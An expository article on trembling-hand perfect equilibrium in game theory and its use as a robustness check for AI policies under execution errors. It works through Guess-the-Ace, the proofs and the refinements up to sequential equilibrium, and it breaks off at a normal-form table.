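# Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium as a robustness test for multi-agent AI policies

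## Games, policies and execution errors

Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed it in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975) as a stricter version of the Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable way to play. Selten's test requires each player's plan to remain a best choice when every player has a small chance of making every possible mistake, as that chance shrinks towards zero. People who train AI systems to act among other agents also worry about mistakes, so the test might serve as a check on robustness.

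### Guess-the-Ace

Miltersen and Sørensen's *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* describes a game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a standard 52-card deck and leaves it face down. Player 1 may quit immediately, in which case no money changes hands. Otherwise, Player 1 offers Player 2 $1000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 2 answers, the dealer turns the card over, and Player 1 pays only if the answer is right.

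A player's *payoff* is the sum that player ends up with. When chance affects the result, as it does here, players compare average payoffs. Guess-the-Ace is a *zero-sum* game because whatever one player wins, the other loses. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each available action in each situation the player can distinguish. Game theorists usually say "strategy"; "policy" is the term in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Each player in Guess-the-Ace has only one decision, so Player 1's policy is just the probability p of making the offer, and Player 2's is the probability q of saying "ace".

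A *best response* is a policy that no other policy beats, given what the other players do. An offer costs Player 1 an average of 1000 × (q/52 + (1 − q) × 51/52) dollars. That cost is lowest, at about $19, when Player 2 always says "ace". Quitting costs nothing, so Player 1's best response is to quit, whatever Player 2 intends to say.

Player 2's average payoff is the same expression multiplied by p. If Player 1 always quits, p is zero and Player 2 earns zero for any q. Every policy of Player 2 is therefore a best response to quitting, including always saying "ace", which is wrong 51 times in 52.

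A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others. If uᵢ is player i's average payoff, πᵢ is player i's policy and π₋ᵢ is the other players' policies, the condition is that uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative policy πᵢ′. In Guess-the-Ace, Player 1 quits in every equilibrium, and the condition does not restrict Player 2.

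If Player 1 makes the offer by mistake, Player 2's reply matters a great deal, because saying "not the ace" is worth about $981 and saying "ace" about $19. Farina (2024), in *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria*, makes this point with the example of a bot that plays a precomputed equilibrium policy against real opponents. Whether the bot profits from an opponent's mistake depends on which of the many equilibria its designers happened to load.

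Standard software can return the silly policy. When Miltersen and Sørensen gave the game to Gambit, a software tool for solving games, it returned an equilibrium in which Player 2 says "ace" with probability 1. Gambit used a standard, efficient algorithm that other researchers had already applied to simplified versions of Texas Hold'em poker with roughly ten million positions each. Two earlier groups of users had found the same defect in the poker policies they computed. Those policies were correct equilibrium policies, but they gave back what they had just gained from an opponent's blunder.

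The algorithm was working correctly. Farina and Sandholm state in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* that an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game carries a guarantee that if the opponent departs from equilibrium play, one's own average payoff stays the same or rises. Both replies in Guess-the-Ace satisfy this guarantee because neither ever earns Player 2 less than zero. The guarantee sets only a minimum payoff, so it allows the $962 difference between the two replies.

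The better reply earns an average of p × $962 more per game than the worse one. With one mistaken offer in a thousand games, that is about 96 cents a game. The better reply is the unique best response for every positive p, however small, but at p = 0 the two replies earn the same. Selten's idea relies on this difference between zero and any positive p.

### Game trees, hidden cards and dominated policies

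Game theorists draw a game with successive moves as a *tree*. Each node is a point where a player must act, each branch is an action, and the payoffs are at the ends. A node can also represent a chance event, with a branch for each outcome. The tree of Guess-the-Ace starts with the shuffle, which puts the ace on top with probability 1/52 and another card on top with probability 51/52. Player 1's choice between quitting and offering appears once on each of these two branches, and so does Player 2's guess.

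An *information set* is a group of decision points that the player to move cannot distinguish. Neither player can see the card, so the two copies of Player 1's first decision form one information set, and the two copies of Player 2's guess form another. A policy must assign the same probabilities at every decision point in a set, so Player 2 cannot say "ace" only when the card is an ace.

A *subgame* is a part of the tree that can be played as a game of its own. It begins at a node that is alone in its information set, contains everything that follows, and does not split any information set. If the dealer turned the card face up before play, Player 2's decision after an offer would start a subgame, and one could ask what a sensible player would do there. With the card face down, the only subgame is the whole game. Subgame perfection, an older refinement of Nash equilibrium that requires equilibrium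 play in every subgame, therefore does not rule out the silly reply here.

A more promising repair, it seems, is to remove weakly dominated policies and keep the equilibria that remain. A policy is *weakly dominated* if some other policy never does worse and sometimes does better. Always saying "ace" is weakly dominated by always saying "not the ace" because the two earn the same if Player 1 quits, and the second earns far more if Player 1 offers. (Farina's notes call this strict dominance, but that would require the second policy to do better in every case, including when Player 1 quits.)

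Rejecting dominated policies works for Guess-the-Ace, but Miltersen and Sørensen change the game slightly to show that it does not work in general. After the guess, Player 1 can now give Player 2 a further $1000. Player 1 gains nothing from this, but could follow a strategy of giving the money only if Player 2 says "ace". Against that strategy, saying "ace" is worth about $1019 to Player 2 and saying "not the ace" about $981, so saying "ace" is no longer dominated. It is still a bad reply because it relies on a later gift that Player 1 has no reason to make, but comparing whole policies case by case does not reveal this flaw.

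Deleting actions also sometimes causes problems when engineers restrict what a learning program may do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which matches the terms of game theory to those of reinforcement learning, points out that deleting strictly dominated actions is always safe, but deleting weakly dominated ones can change the set of equilibria, and the result can depend on the order of deletion.

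### What counts as an execution error

The theory represents a mistake as a *tremble*, a small probability forced onto every action. A tremble is meant to model an *execution error*, in which the agent's policy selects one action and a different one is carried out. For example, Player 1's program selects "quit", but a fault in the connection sends the offer instead.

An unwanted offer can also have other causes. The program may misread the screen and mistake the game for one in which making offers earns money. It then sends the offer it selected, so the error is in its perception of the state. A programmer may also have entered the payoffs with the wrong sign, so that the program makes the offer because it treats paying out $1000 as a gain. Or the policy may make bad choices by design. In ε-greedy exploration, a common training method, the program usually takes the action it currently rates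 best, but with probability ε it takes a random one to learn what the alternatives are worth. If such a program makes an offer in 5% of its games, those offers are part of its policy and are executed correctly.

Player 2 sees an offer in all of these cases and has the same best reply. The causes still need separating because they produce different patterns of error. A program with the wrong sign in its payoffs makes the offer in every game, not with a small probability. A program that misreads screens will tend to err whenever a screen of the same kind comes up. When errors come from exploration, the designer sets their rate and can turn exploration off. Assuming a small chance of any other action is a natural first guess only for the faulty connection, and it may be a bad guess even there.

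Robotics researchers distinguish faults by where they enter the control process. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robot arms with some faults that affect what the policy receives, such as a blocked camera or a noisy reading of the arm's position, and others that affect the command after the policy has issued it. Dropped commands, which are lost after the policy selects a movement, are a clear example of execution errors. Averaged over seven robot policies, the success rate was about 70% of the undisturbed rate with dropped commands and about 48% with delayed commands. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction for teams of agents, and lists actuator errors, communication failures and power fluctuations among the reasons an agent might act at random.

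The best-known case of an execution error by a game-playing program involves Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. During the match it made a move that some outside analysts thought was weak and others suspected was part of an oblique strategy. According to Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014), which draws on a book by the programmer Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the team eventually traced the move to a bug that made the computer play a different move from the one it had calculated to be best. The analysts could not recognise the execution error from the board because they saw only the move played and did not know which move the policy had selected.

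Some benchmarks resolve that difficulty by introducing errors deliberately. In the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari video games on which researchers train and compare programs, the software by default ignores the program's choice with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. This is meant to favour programs that can control the game over those that have merely found one good sequence of moves. Researchers therefore know the exact error rate and the replacement action, which is always the previous action rather than one drawn at random from the whole list.

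The third case is language-model agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *PACT* (2026) shows a model that correctly names the button marked "VIEW RESULTS" as its target and then clicks on an unrelated size option. It also shows the model faithfully carrying out a wrong plan, which is not an execution error. *OSReward* (2026) similarly separates "action errors" (right plan, right target, wrong click or keystroke) from errors of perception, planning and memory. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) offers a practical rule for telling them apart, counting a missed click as an action error only if the model's written reasoning shows that it had identified the right target.

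This case is less clear than the chess one because the same model produced both the plan and the coordinates of the click. The click was an execution error if "the policy" means only the plan. If it means the whole model, from screen image to coordinates, the policy selected the wrong spot and the computer correctly clicked there. Either usage is acceptable, but an analyst has to choose one before counting execution errors. A fault outside the model is an execution error under both. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one from August 2025, when new code for selecting the next piece of text triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the company's chips.

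### The question

Garrido-Merchán's concordance pairs trembling-hand perfection with a policy's robustness to execution noise. It grades each of its pairings, and this one gets the weakest grade, "structural analogy", which is for a likeness that breaks down under conditions one can state. The strongest grade is for two names for one object, and the next is for a correspondence that a theorem supports. Elsewhere in the work, Garrido-Merchán claims more boldly that hardware that occasionally executes the wrong action will push a policy off any equilibrium that fails the trembling-hand test.

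In Guess-the-Ace, that holds only if Player 2 is still learning and sees enough mistaken offers to learn from. A Player 2 trained against an opponent that never errs earns zero whatever it says, so its training gives it no reason to prefer one answer to the other. If its designers then freeze the policy and deploy it, it can no longer learn from mistaken offers. It keeps saying "ace" and loses about $962 in expected winnings each time it receives one.

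In Guess-the-Ace, requiring best responses under small random errors does tell us something useful about a learned policy, because it rules out the reply that wastes the opponent's mistake and keeps the one that profits from it. But the game is an unusually simple example. Player 1 can make only one mistake, and its probability, as long as it isn't zero, doesn't affect which reply is best. A robot or software agent can go wrong in thousands of ways, some far more likely than others, and the best preparation for one error may be a poor preparation for another.

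## The definition of trembling-hand perfect equilibrium

### What Selten set out to repair

Selten had already tried to exclude equilibria that rely on bad behaviour in situations the players never reach. In a 1965 article on competing firms, and again in 1973, Selten called an equilibrium "perfect" if it prescribes equilibrium play in every subgame. *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (Van Damme, 1991) describes the kind of plan this rules out. Player 1 either stops the game or continues, and if Player 1 continues, Player 2 picks a reply that is good for both players or one that is bad for both. If Player 2 plans the bad reply, Player 1 does best to stop. Player 2 then never has to move, so the bad plan does not lower Player 2's payoff, and the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. But Player 2's decision starts a subgame, and the bad reply is not a best response there, so the equilibrium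 is not perfect in the 1965 sense.

Van Damme then gives Player 1 a second way of continuing, with the same consequences as the first, and hides from Player 2 which one Player 1 used. Player 2's two decision points now form one information set, so neither starts a subgame. The bad plan becomes acceptable again, although the payoffs have not changed. The same problem occurs in Guess-the-Ace.

In 1975, Selten acknowledged that his old definition of perfect equilibrium "does not remove all difficulties" with unreached parts of a game. He called his earlier use of the word "perfect" "premature" and renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" so that he could use "perfect" for a new concept.

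To see that stopping is right, Player 1 has to know what would happen if play continued, but play never continues when rational players follow the equilibrium. Van Damme presents perturbed games as a way to handle such hypothetical situations. The analyst replaces the game with a slightly different one in which play reaches every information set, finds its equilibria, and then lets the difference shrink to zero. In Selten's version, the difference is that players make mistakes.

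### Perturbed games and their limits

The definition is simplest for a game in *normal form*, where each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. (The next section deals with mistakes at separate decisions.) Each action a of each player i is assigned a minimum probability ηᵢ(a) greater than zero. The minimums can differ between actions and between players, but each player's must add up to less than 1. The *perturbed game* has the same players and payoffs as the original, but player i may only use policies that satisfy πᵢ(a) ≥ ηᵢ(a) for every action. Every permitted policy is therefore *fully mixed*, meaning it gives every action positive probability. In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, a player gives any action that is not a best response exactly its minimum probability.

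Suppose every minimum probability in Guess-the-Ace is 0.01. Player 1 then makes the offer with probability 0.01, and because offers now occur, Player 2 says "ace" with probability only 0.01. This is the only equilibrium of the perturbed game. As the minimums fall to zero, it approaches the profile in which Player 1 always quits and Player 2 always says "not the ace".

A profile π is a *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* if there is a sequence of perturbed games, with minimum probabilities all tending to zero, and an equilibrium σᵏ of the k-th game for each k, such that σᵏ converges to π. One can think of π as what the players intend and σᵏ as what they actually do, mistakes included.

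*Distance-based Equilibria in Normal-Form Games* (2020) states the definition in another form, without perturbed games. A profile π is trembling-hand perfect if some sequence of fully mixed profiles σ¹, σ², … converges to π and each player's policy πᵢ is a best response to the other players' policies σᵏ₋ᵢ for every k.

The first form implies the second. If πᵢ uses an action, the action's probability in σᵏ tends to a positive number while its minimum probability tends to zero, so from some k onwards its probability is above the minimum. In an equilibrium of a perturbed game, only best responses are played with more than their minimum probability. Every action that πᵢ uses is therefore a best response to σᵏ₋ᵢ for all large enough k, and so is πᵢ itself. Dropping the early members of the sequence gives the second form.

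The other direction starts with the fully mixed profiles σᵏ. For each action that πᵢ does not use, the minimum is the action's probability in σᵏ, which tends to zero. For each action that πᵢ does use, the minimum can be anything below its probability in σᵏ that also tends to zero. Only best responses then have more than their minimum probability, so σᵏ is an equilibrium of the perturbed game. This step requires that the minimums can differ between actions.

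*The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014) uses a third version, which is convenient for computation. An *ε-perfect equilibrium* is a fully mixed profile in which every action with probability above ε is a best response. It is usually not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, but the limits of ε-perfect equilibria as ε goes to zero are exactly the trembling-hand perfect equilibria.

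Every trembling-hand perfect profile is a Nash equilibrium. If πᵢ earns at least as much as any alternative against each σᵏ₋ᵢ, it also does so against their limit π₋ᵢ, because average payoffs change continuously with the probabilities.

Selten proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that passes, provided that players remember what they have previously known and done. For normal-form games the proof has two steps:

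1. *Fixed point.* In a perturbed game, each player's permitted policies form a closed, bounded and convex set, and a player's average payoff is continuous and linear in that player's own policy. These are the conditions for Nash's original existence argument, in which a fixed-point theorem supplies a profile where every policy is a best response among those permitted. So every perturbed game has an equilibrium.
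2. *Compactness.* Set every minimum to 1/k, starting with k larger than any player's number of actions, and take an equilibrium σᵏ for each k. These profiles all lie in one closed and bounded set, so some subsequence converges to a profile in that set. That limit passes by definition.

The argument shows that a suitable equilibrium exists, but it gives no quick way to find one.

### A game where one equilibrium survives

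Garrido-Merchán illustrates the definition with a game in which two players always receive the same payoff. Player 1 chooses a or b, and Player 2 chooses c or d.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0 |
| **b** | 1 | 1 |

The only bad outcome is (a, d). The profiles (a, c), (b, c) and (b, d) are all Nash equilibria, because each gives every player the maximum payoff of 1.

Suppose the profile is (a, c), but Player 2 plays d by mistake with probability 0.01. Action a then gives Player 1 an average payoff of 0.99 and b gives 1, so a is no longer a best response. For any positive error rate ε, the payoffs are 1 − ε and 1, so no sequence of fully mixed profiles can support (a, c). The profile (b, d) fails for the same reason, since if Player 1 plays a by mistake with probability 0.01, d gives Player 2 an average payoff of 0.99 and c gives 1. The profile (b, c) passes because b and c each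 give the player who chooses them a payoff of 1 whatever the other player does.

The game also has mixed equilibria, such as Player 1 choosing b while Player 2 tosses a coin between c and d. These fail too, because each gives some probability to a or d.

The surviving profile, (b, c), is also the best of the three for the pair when both players can make mistakes. Suppose each player's intended action is replaced by the other action with probability 0.01. If they intend (b, c), they get the bad outcome only when both err, which happens on average once in 10,000 games. If they intend (a, c), they get it when only Player 2 errs, which happens on average 99 times in 10,000. In a test without errors, all three profiles would get the same perfect score.

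Garrido-Merchán interprets the sequence σᵏ as an exploration schedule, in which the rate of random actions falls gradually to zero during training. The details of the schedule can affect which actions are best in some other games, but not in this one, because b beats a and c beats d at every positive error rate.

### One pattern of mistakes or every pattern

The definition requires only *some* sequence of fully mixed profiles, so an analyst who wants to show that an equilibrium passes can choose which mistakes are more likely than others. The table below gives Player 1's payoffs in a game where this choice matters. Player 2 earns 1 from L and 0 from M or R, so Player 2 always intends L.

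| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

T protects Player 1 against a slip by Player 2 to M, and B protects against a slip to R. If the slip to M has probability 0.01 and the slip to R has probability 0.001, T earns 0.999 and B earns 0.99. If the probabilities are swapped, B is better by the same amount. Both (T, L) and (B, L) therefore pass Selten's test, each under a suitable sequence of slip probabilities. Any mixture of T and B also passes, because the two slips can be made equally likely.

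A stricter test would require a policy to be a best response, from some point on, along *every* sequence of fully mixed profiles that converges to the equilibrium. *Distance-based Equilibria in Normal-Form Games* attributes this condition, called "truly perfect equilibrium", to Elon Kohlberg (1981). No equilibrium of the T/B game satisfies it. T fails when R is the more likely slip, B fails when M is, and a mixture of the two fails in both cases. Flesch, Kops and colleagues (2025), in *A general definition of perfect equilibrium*, note that some games also have no strictly perfect equilibrium, a closely related concept.

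Selten's weaker condition guarantees that at least one equilibrium passes, but it makes a pass less informative than a failure. According to *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, an equilibrium that fails cannot be a good prediction under any "conceivable" theory of rare mistakes. Passing shows only that the equilibrium is reasonable under at least one such theory, which may poorly describe the mistakes a particular machine makes.

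### Strict equilibria

Even the stricter test is passed by every *strict equilibrium*, one in which any player who changes policy alone ends up worse off. Let δ be the smallest amount that any player loses by switching to another action while the others play as intended. It is positive because the game has finitely many players and actions. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs in the game, and let ε be the probability that at least one of the other players errs.

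With probability 1 − ε nobody else errs, and switching costs at least δ. With probability ε somebody does err, and switching gains at most R. On average, then, switching costs at least

(1 − ε)δ − εR,

which is positive whenever ε < δ/(δ + R). Along any sequence of fully mixed profiles that converges to the equilibrium, ε tends to zero and eventually falls below this threshold. From then on, the equilibrium policies are the only best responses. Every strict equilibrium therefore passes, whichever mistakes are more likely.

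If δ is 1 and R is 9, the argument applies to error rates up to 10%. When R is large compared with δ, the threshold can be much lower than a real machine's error rate, a practical problem that a later section discusses.

A strict Nash equilibrium always passes the test, but an equilibrium can pass without being strict. In the common-payoff game, the profile (b, c) passes but is not strict, because Player 1 could switch to a and still earn 1. Any fully mixed Nash equilibrium, such as both players choosing rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, also passes, because the constant sequence that repeats the equilibrium meets the definition.

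### Weakly dominated policies

In a normal-form game, a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium never includes a weakly dominated policy. A fully mixed profile gives positive probability to every combination of the other players' policies, including those against which the dominating policy does better, so the dominated policy cannot be a best response. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, point out that this guarantee fails when players err separately at each decision, as they do in the next section.

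With two players, the converse also holds, so an equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if and only if neither policy is weakly dominated (Miltersen, 2008, *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard*). The proof uses the standard result that an undominated policy π₁ is a best response to at least one fully mixed policy ρ of the opponent. Since π₁ is also a best response to the equilibrium policy π₂, it is a best response to any mixture of π₂ and ρ. Let Player 2 follow π₂ with probability 1 − 1/k and ρ with probability 1/k. These mixtures are fully mixed and converge to π₂ as k grows, and π₁ is a best response to every one of them. The same construction works for π₂. Linear programming can therefore check a two-player equilibrium efficiently by testing each policy for weak dominance.

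With three players, an equilibrium can fail even though nobody uses a dominated policy. A small case of Miltersen's construction shows why. Players 2 and 3 can each stay out, or enter and play H or T, and they earn zero whatever happens. Player 1 chooses between a safe action S and two gambles, A and B. If either opponent stays out, Player 1 receives 0.6 regardless. If both enter, the payoffs are:

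- S pays 0.6.
- A pays 0 if both opponents play H, and 1 otherwise.
- B pays 0 if both opponents play T, and 1 otherwise.

The profile in which Player 1 plays S and the others stay out is a Nash equilibrium. S is not dominated, because any mixture of A and B earns at most 0.5 in at least one of two cases, when both opponents play H or when both play T.

Suppose Players 2 and 3 sometimes enter by mistake, and their errors are independent. Given that both have entered, the outcomes HH and TT cannot both have probability above one quarter. At least one of the gambles therefore has an expected payoff of 0.75 or more in that event, compared with 0.6 from S. When either opponent stays out, all three actions give the same payoff. S is therefore not a best response to any fully mixed profile, so the equilibrium is not trembling-hand perfect.

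The result would be different if a shared fault made both opponents enter together and play H half the time and T the other half. Each gamble would then earn 0.5, and S would be the best choice. Selten's definition excludes such a fault because each player's policy trembles independently of the others'. In a two-player game, each player faces only one opponent, so there can be no correlation between opponents' trembles.

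Allowing only independent errors also makes the test hard to apply. In Miltersen's general construction, the equilibrium passes if the opponents, randomising independently, can hold Player 1 below the safe payoff, and fails if they cannot hold Player 1 down to it. Computing how low they can hold Player 1's payoff is NP-hard, so there is no efficient general method for checking a three-player equilibrium unless P = NP. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), Kristoffer Hansen later showed that the problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

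### Very large populations

The definition so far requires a finite list of actions. If an action can be any number between 0 and 1, no policy can give every number positive probability. Best responses can also shift slightly with each perturbation, approaching the equilibrium without reaching it. Flesch and colleagues therefore use two sequences, one of perturbed profiles and one of exact best responses to them, and require both to converge to the equilibrium. For finite games, their definition is equivalent to Selten's.

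*Trembling-Hand Perfection in Mean Field Games* (Campi, Di Persio and Zorzi, 2026) applies this idea to mean field games, which model populations so large that no individual affects the whole. Each individual chooses a best response to the distribution of everyone's states, such as their positions. The population is in equilibrium when these best responses reproduce that distribution.

A tremble in this setting is a perturbation of the whole population's behaviour that satisfies two conditions. First, the population must spread over all possible plans of action, so that every plan, together with its near neighbours, has positive probability. Second, the distribution of states must be one that these plans produce. Without the second condition, one could pair the perturbed plans with the original distribution of states. Individuals would then have nothing new to respond to, and every equilibrium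 would pass. Graber (2025) had earlier added random noise to the way states evolve and let it vanish, in *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium for a certain class of mean field games*. Campi and colleagues leave those dynamics unchanged and perturb only what individuals do.

Their main theorem states that at least one equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect under fairly general conditions. Payoffs and dynamics must be continuous and must not grow too fast, and extreme actions must reduce payoffs enough to be unattractive, but actions need not be bounded. The proof starts with bounded actions and follows the same two steps as for finite games. A fixed-point theorem gives a population in which a share 1 − ε responds optimally and a share ε follows a fixed, fully spread-out tremble, and compactness gives a limit as ε goes to zero. The proof then extends the result to unbounded actions by imposing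 a bound and gradually raising it. Whether the same equilibria emerge from games with many, but finitely many, trembling players is still open.

In their example, individuals start at position zero and choose a speed between 0 and 1 to the right, with some random drift. Each individual's reward is their own final position multiplied by the population's average final position. The only two equilibria are everyone choosing speed 0 and everyone choosing speed 1. Speed 0 is a best response only because the average is zero, which makes every individual's reward zero on average whatever they do. If mistakes can only move individuals to the right, any tremble makes the average positive and speed 1 the unique best response, so only the equilibrium at speed 1 is trembling-hand perfect. If individuals can also move left, mistakes in the two directions can cancel out exactly and leave the average at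 zero, so the equilibrium at speed 0 is trembling-hand perfect as well.

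## Errors at each decision and the link to subgame perfection

### Backward induction

A profile is a *subgame perfect equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. When players can see everything that has happened so far, an analyst can find such a profile by *backward induction*. The analyst picks the best action at each of the last decisions in the tree, replaces each decision with the payoffs that follow from that action, then repeats this for the decisions before them.

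Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, applies the method to a firm that threatens a price war against any newcomer. If the newcomer stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 300. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives the newcomer 40 and the incumbent 50, or fight, which gives the newcomer −10 and the incumbent 0. It is a Nash equilibrium for the newcomer to stay out and the incumbent to plan to fight, but one of the kind Selten set out to exclude in 1965. Backward induction starts with the incumbent's decision, where it chooses to share because sharing earns 50 and fighting earns 0. A newcomer who expects this earns 40 by entering, so the only subgame perfect equilibrium is entry followed by sharing.

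This argument can fail with only a little hidden information. In Rasmusen's *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (2005), the newcomer is weak or strong with equal probability, and the incumbent does not know which. Fighting now earns the incumbent 1 against a weak newcomer and 0 against a strong one, so sharing is still far better in both cases. But the incumbent's two decision points form one information set, so the only subgame is the whole game. The empty threat is therefore subgame perfect, as Rasmusen puts it, "by a technicality". Trembles rule it out because, each time the newcomer enters by mistake, the incumbent earns at least 49 less by fighting than by sharing.

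In many games, the only subgame is the whole game. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, notes that this happens when payoffs depend on an initial chance event that some players do not observe, even if everyone sees everyone else's actions. In poker, hands stay hidden until the betting is over, so no decision after the deal starts a subgame and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

Simultaneous choices have the same effect. The previous section's game with actions a, b, c and d has no subgame except itself, so its equilibrium (a, c) is subgame perfect. But (a, c) fails Selten's test, because b is better than a if there is any chance that the other player chooses d. Whether passing Selten's test guarantees subgame perfection depends on how one models mistakes in a game with several decisions.

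### A separate copy of the player for each decision

Any game tree becomes a normal-form game if each player chooses a complete plan at the start, with an action for each of their information sets. Selten considered this form inadequate because subgame perfection "cannot be detected in the normal form". The 1975 paper therefore introduced the *agent form*, in which a separate copy of the player controls each information set. (Game theorists call these copies "agents", but they are not AI agents.) Each copy receives the player's payoff but chooses only its own action, taking the other copies' and players' behaviour as given.

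An *extensive-form perfect equilibrium* is a profile that passes the trembling-hand test in the agent form. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, sets out the error model behind it. At each information set h, the player suffers a moment of "insanity" with a small probability εₕ, and then takes each action c with some positive probability σₕ(c). If the player intends to take c with probability πₕ(c), the probability of actually taking it is

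(1 − εₕ) πₕ(c) + εₕ σₕ(c).

Errors at different information sets are independent, even when the same player makes them, so a player who has just made an error is no more likely than before to make another. This model fits a robot that loses each command with the same small probability, but not one with a damaged motor that disrupts every later movement.

### Why the test implies subgame perfection

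Every extensive-form perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect. The proof below follows Manea's. Let π be such an equilibrium, and let σ¹, σ², … be fully mixed profiles that converge to π, such that each copy's choice in π is a best response to every σᵏ.

1. *Trembles reach every decision.* The probability of reaching a node is the product of the probabilities of all the actions and chance events on the way to it. In σᵏ, all of these are positive.
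2. *Every choice affects the average payoff.* Take an information set h and let p be the probability that play reaches it. The player's average payoff is A + p × V(c), where V(c) is the average payoff from taking action c once play has reached h, and A is the contribution of games that miss h. The choice at h changes neither A nor p. Since p is positive, the copy in charge of h can only do its best by choosing an action with the highest V.
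3. *Optimality survives the limit.* V(c) depends on how likely each node in h is once play has reached h, and on what everyone does afterwards. The likelihoods lie between 0 and 1, so they converge along some subsequence, and later behaviour converges to π. Because V changes continuously with both, an action that is at least as good as another for every k is still at least as good in the limit.
4. *Changing several decisions does not help either.* Suppose a player could gain in some subgame by changing several decisions. By step 3, the player loses nothing by changing the last of them back to what π prescribes. The same then applies to the one before, and so on until the player is following π again. The player has lost nothing on the way back, so there was no gain to begin with.

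No player can therefore gain by changing policy in any subgame, which is the definition of subgame perfection. Step 4 requires players to remember their own past actions and information. Otherwise, changing an early decision could affect the probability of each node in a later information set.

Guess-the-Ace shows why the order of the steps matters. Player 2's two replies differ in average payoff by p × $962, where p is the probability of a mistaken offer, so this difference goes to zero as p does. The replies differ in V by $962 for every positive p, so that difference is still $962 in the limit.

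### Sequential equilibrium

Step 3 produces a probability for each node in every information set, which subgame perfection does not require. David Kreps and Robert Wilson called these probabilities beliefs and made them part of the definition of *sequential equilibrium* in 1982. A sequential equilibrium consists of a profile of policies and a set of beliefs. At every information set, each player's policy must be the best available given the beliefs and the other players' policies. The beliefs must also be the limit of beliefs calculated by Bayes' rule from some sequence of fully mixed profiles that converges to the equilibrium.

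If Player 1 never makes an offer in Guess-the-Ace, Bayes' rule does not determine what Player 2 should believe after one, because the calculation divides by zero. Player 2 could then be certain that the top card is the ace, and "ace" would be the best reply. The condition on beliefs prevents this. Player 1 cannot see the card, so mistaken offers must be equally likely whatever the card is. After an offer, the probability of the ace is therefore still 1/52, and "not the ace" is the only best reply. In more complicated games, the condition involves strong assumptions about errors. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 2* that trembles have to be independent across players and information sets, and that all players have to agree on which errors are more likely.

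Every extensive-form perfect equilibrium is sequential. Steps 1 to 3 of the proof supply the beliefs and show that no change at a single information set helps, and step 4 extends this to changes at several. Every sequential equilibrium is also subgame perfect, because a policy that is optimal at every information set is optimal in every subgame. Neither converse holds. The silly reply in Guess-the-Ace belongs to an equilibrium that is subgame perfect but not sequential. The equilibrium (a, c) is sequential, as is every Nash equilibrium of a simultaneous-move game, but it is not trembling-hand perfect. Selten's test requires a to be a best response while d still has positive probability, whereas sequential equilibrium requires this only in the limit, where a and b both earn 1.

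The two concepts can disagree only when payoffs tie in this way. Van Damme reports a theorem that, for almost all payoffs at the ends of a given tree, the sequential equilibria and the extensive-form perfect equilibria are the same. "Almost all" means that payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being an exception. For example, if the payoff of (a, c) rises from 1 to 1.001, the profile becomes a strict equilibrium and passes both tests. If it falls to 0.999, the profile is no longer a Nash equilibrium and fails both. According to Blume and Meier, the theorem also covers quasi-perfect equilibria, the subject of the next section.

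This theorem is of limited help for AI systems because designers do not draw rewards at random. If a program earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, many outcomes tie exactly. Breaking a tie also does little to make a policy more robust. With a payoff of 1.001 for (a, c), action a earns 1.001 × (1 − ε) when Player 2 errs with probability ε, while b earns 1. Action a is better only if Player 2 errs less than about once in a thousand games. Manea gives a similar example in which an equilibrium passes Selten's test for every positive value of a small bonus but fails when the bonus is zero. An engineer could therefore turn a failure into a pass with a tiny change to the rewards, without making the policy safer at realistic error rates.

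### Slips between whole plans

The proof used the agent form. If players instead tremble between complete plans, as in the ordinary normal form, a profile can pass Selten's test without being subgame perfect. Van Damme and Manea both show this with small games, and the game below works the same way.

Player 1 first chooses In or Out. Out ends the game with a payoff of 5 for Player 1 and 0 for Player 2. After In, Player 2 can stop or go, and stopping gives both players a payoff of 1. If Player 2 goes, Player 1 picks C, which gives both players 3, or D, which gives both 0. By backward induction, Player 1 would pick C, so Player 2 should go. Player 1 still chooses Out at the start, because 5 is more than 3.

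In the normal form, Player 1 chooses between three plans:

| | stop | go |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| **In-C** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **In-D** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

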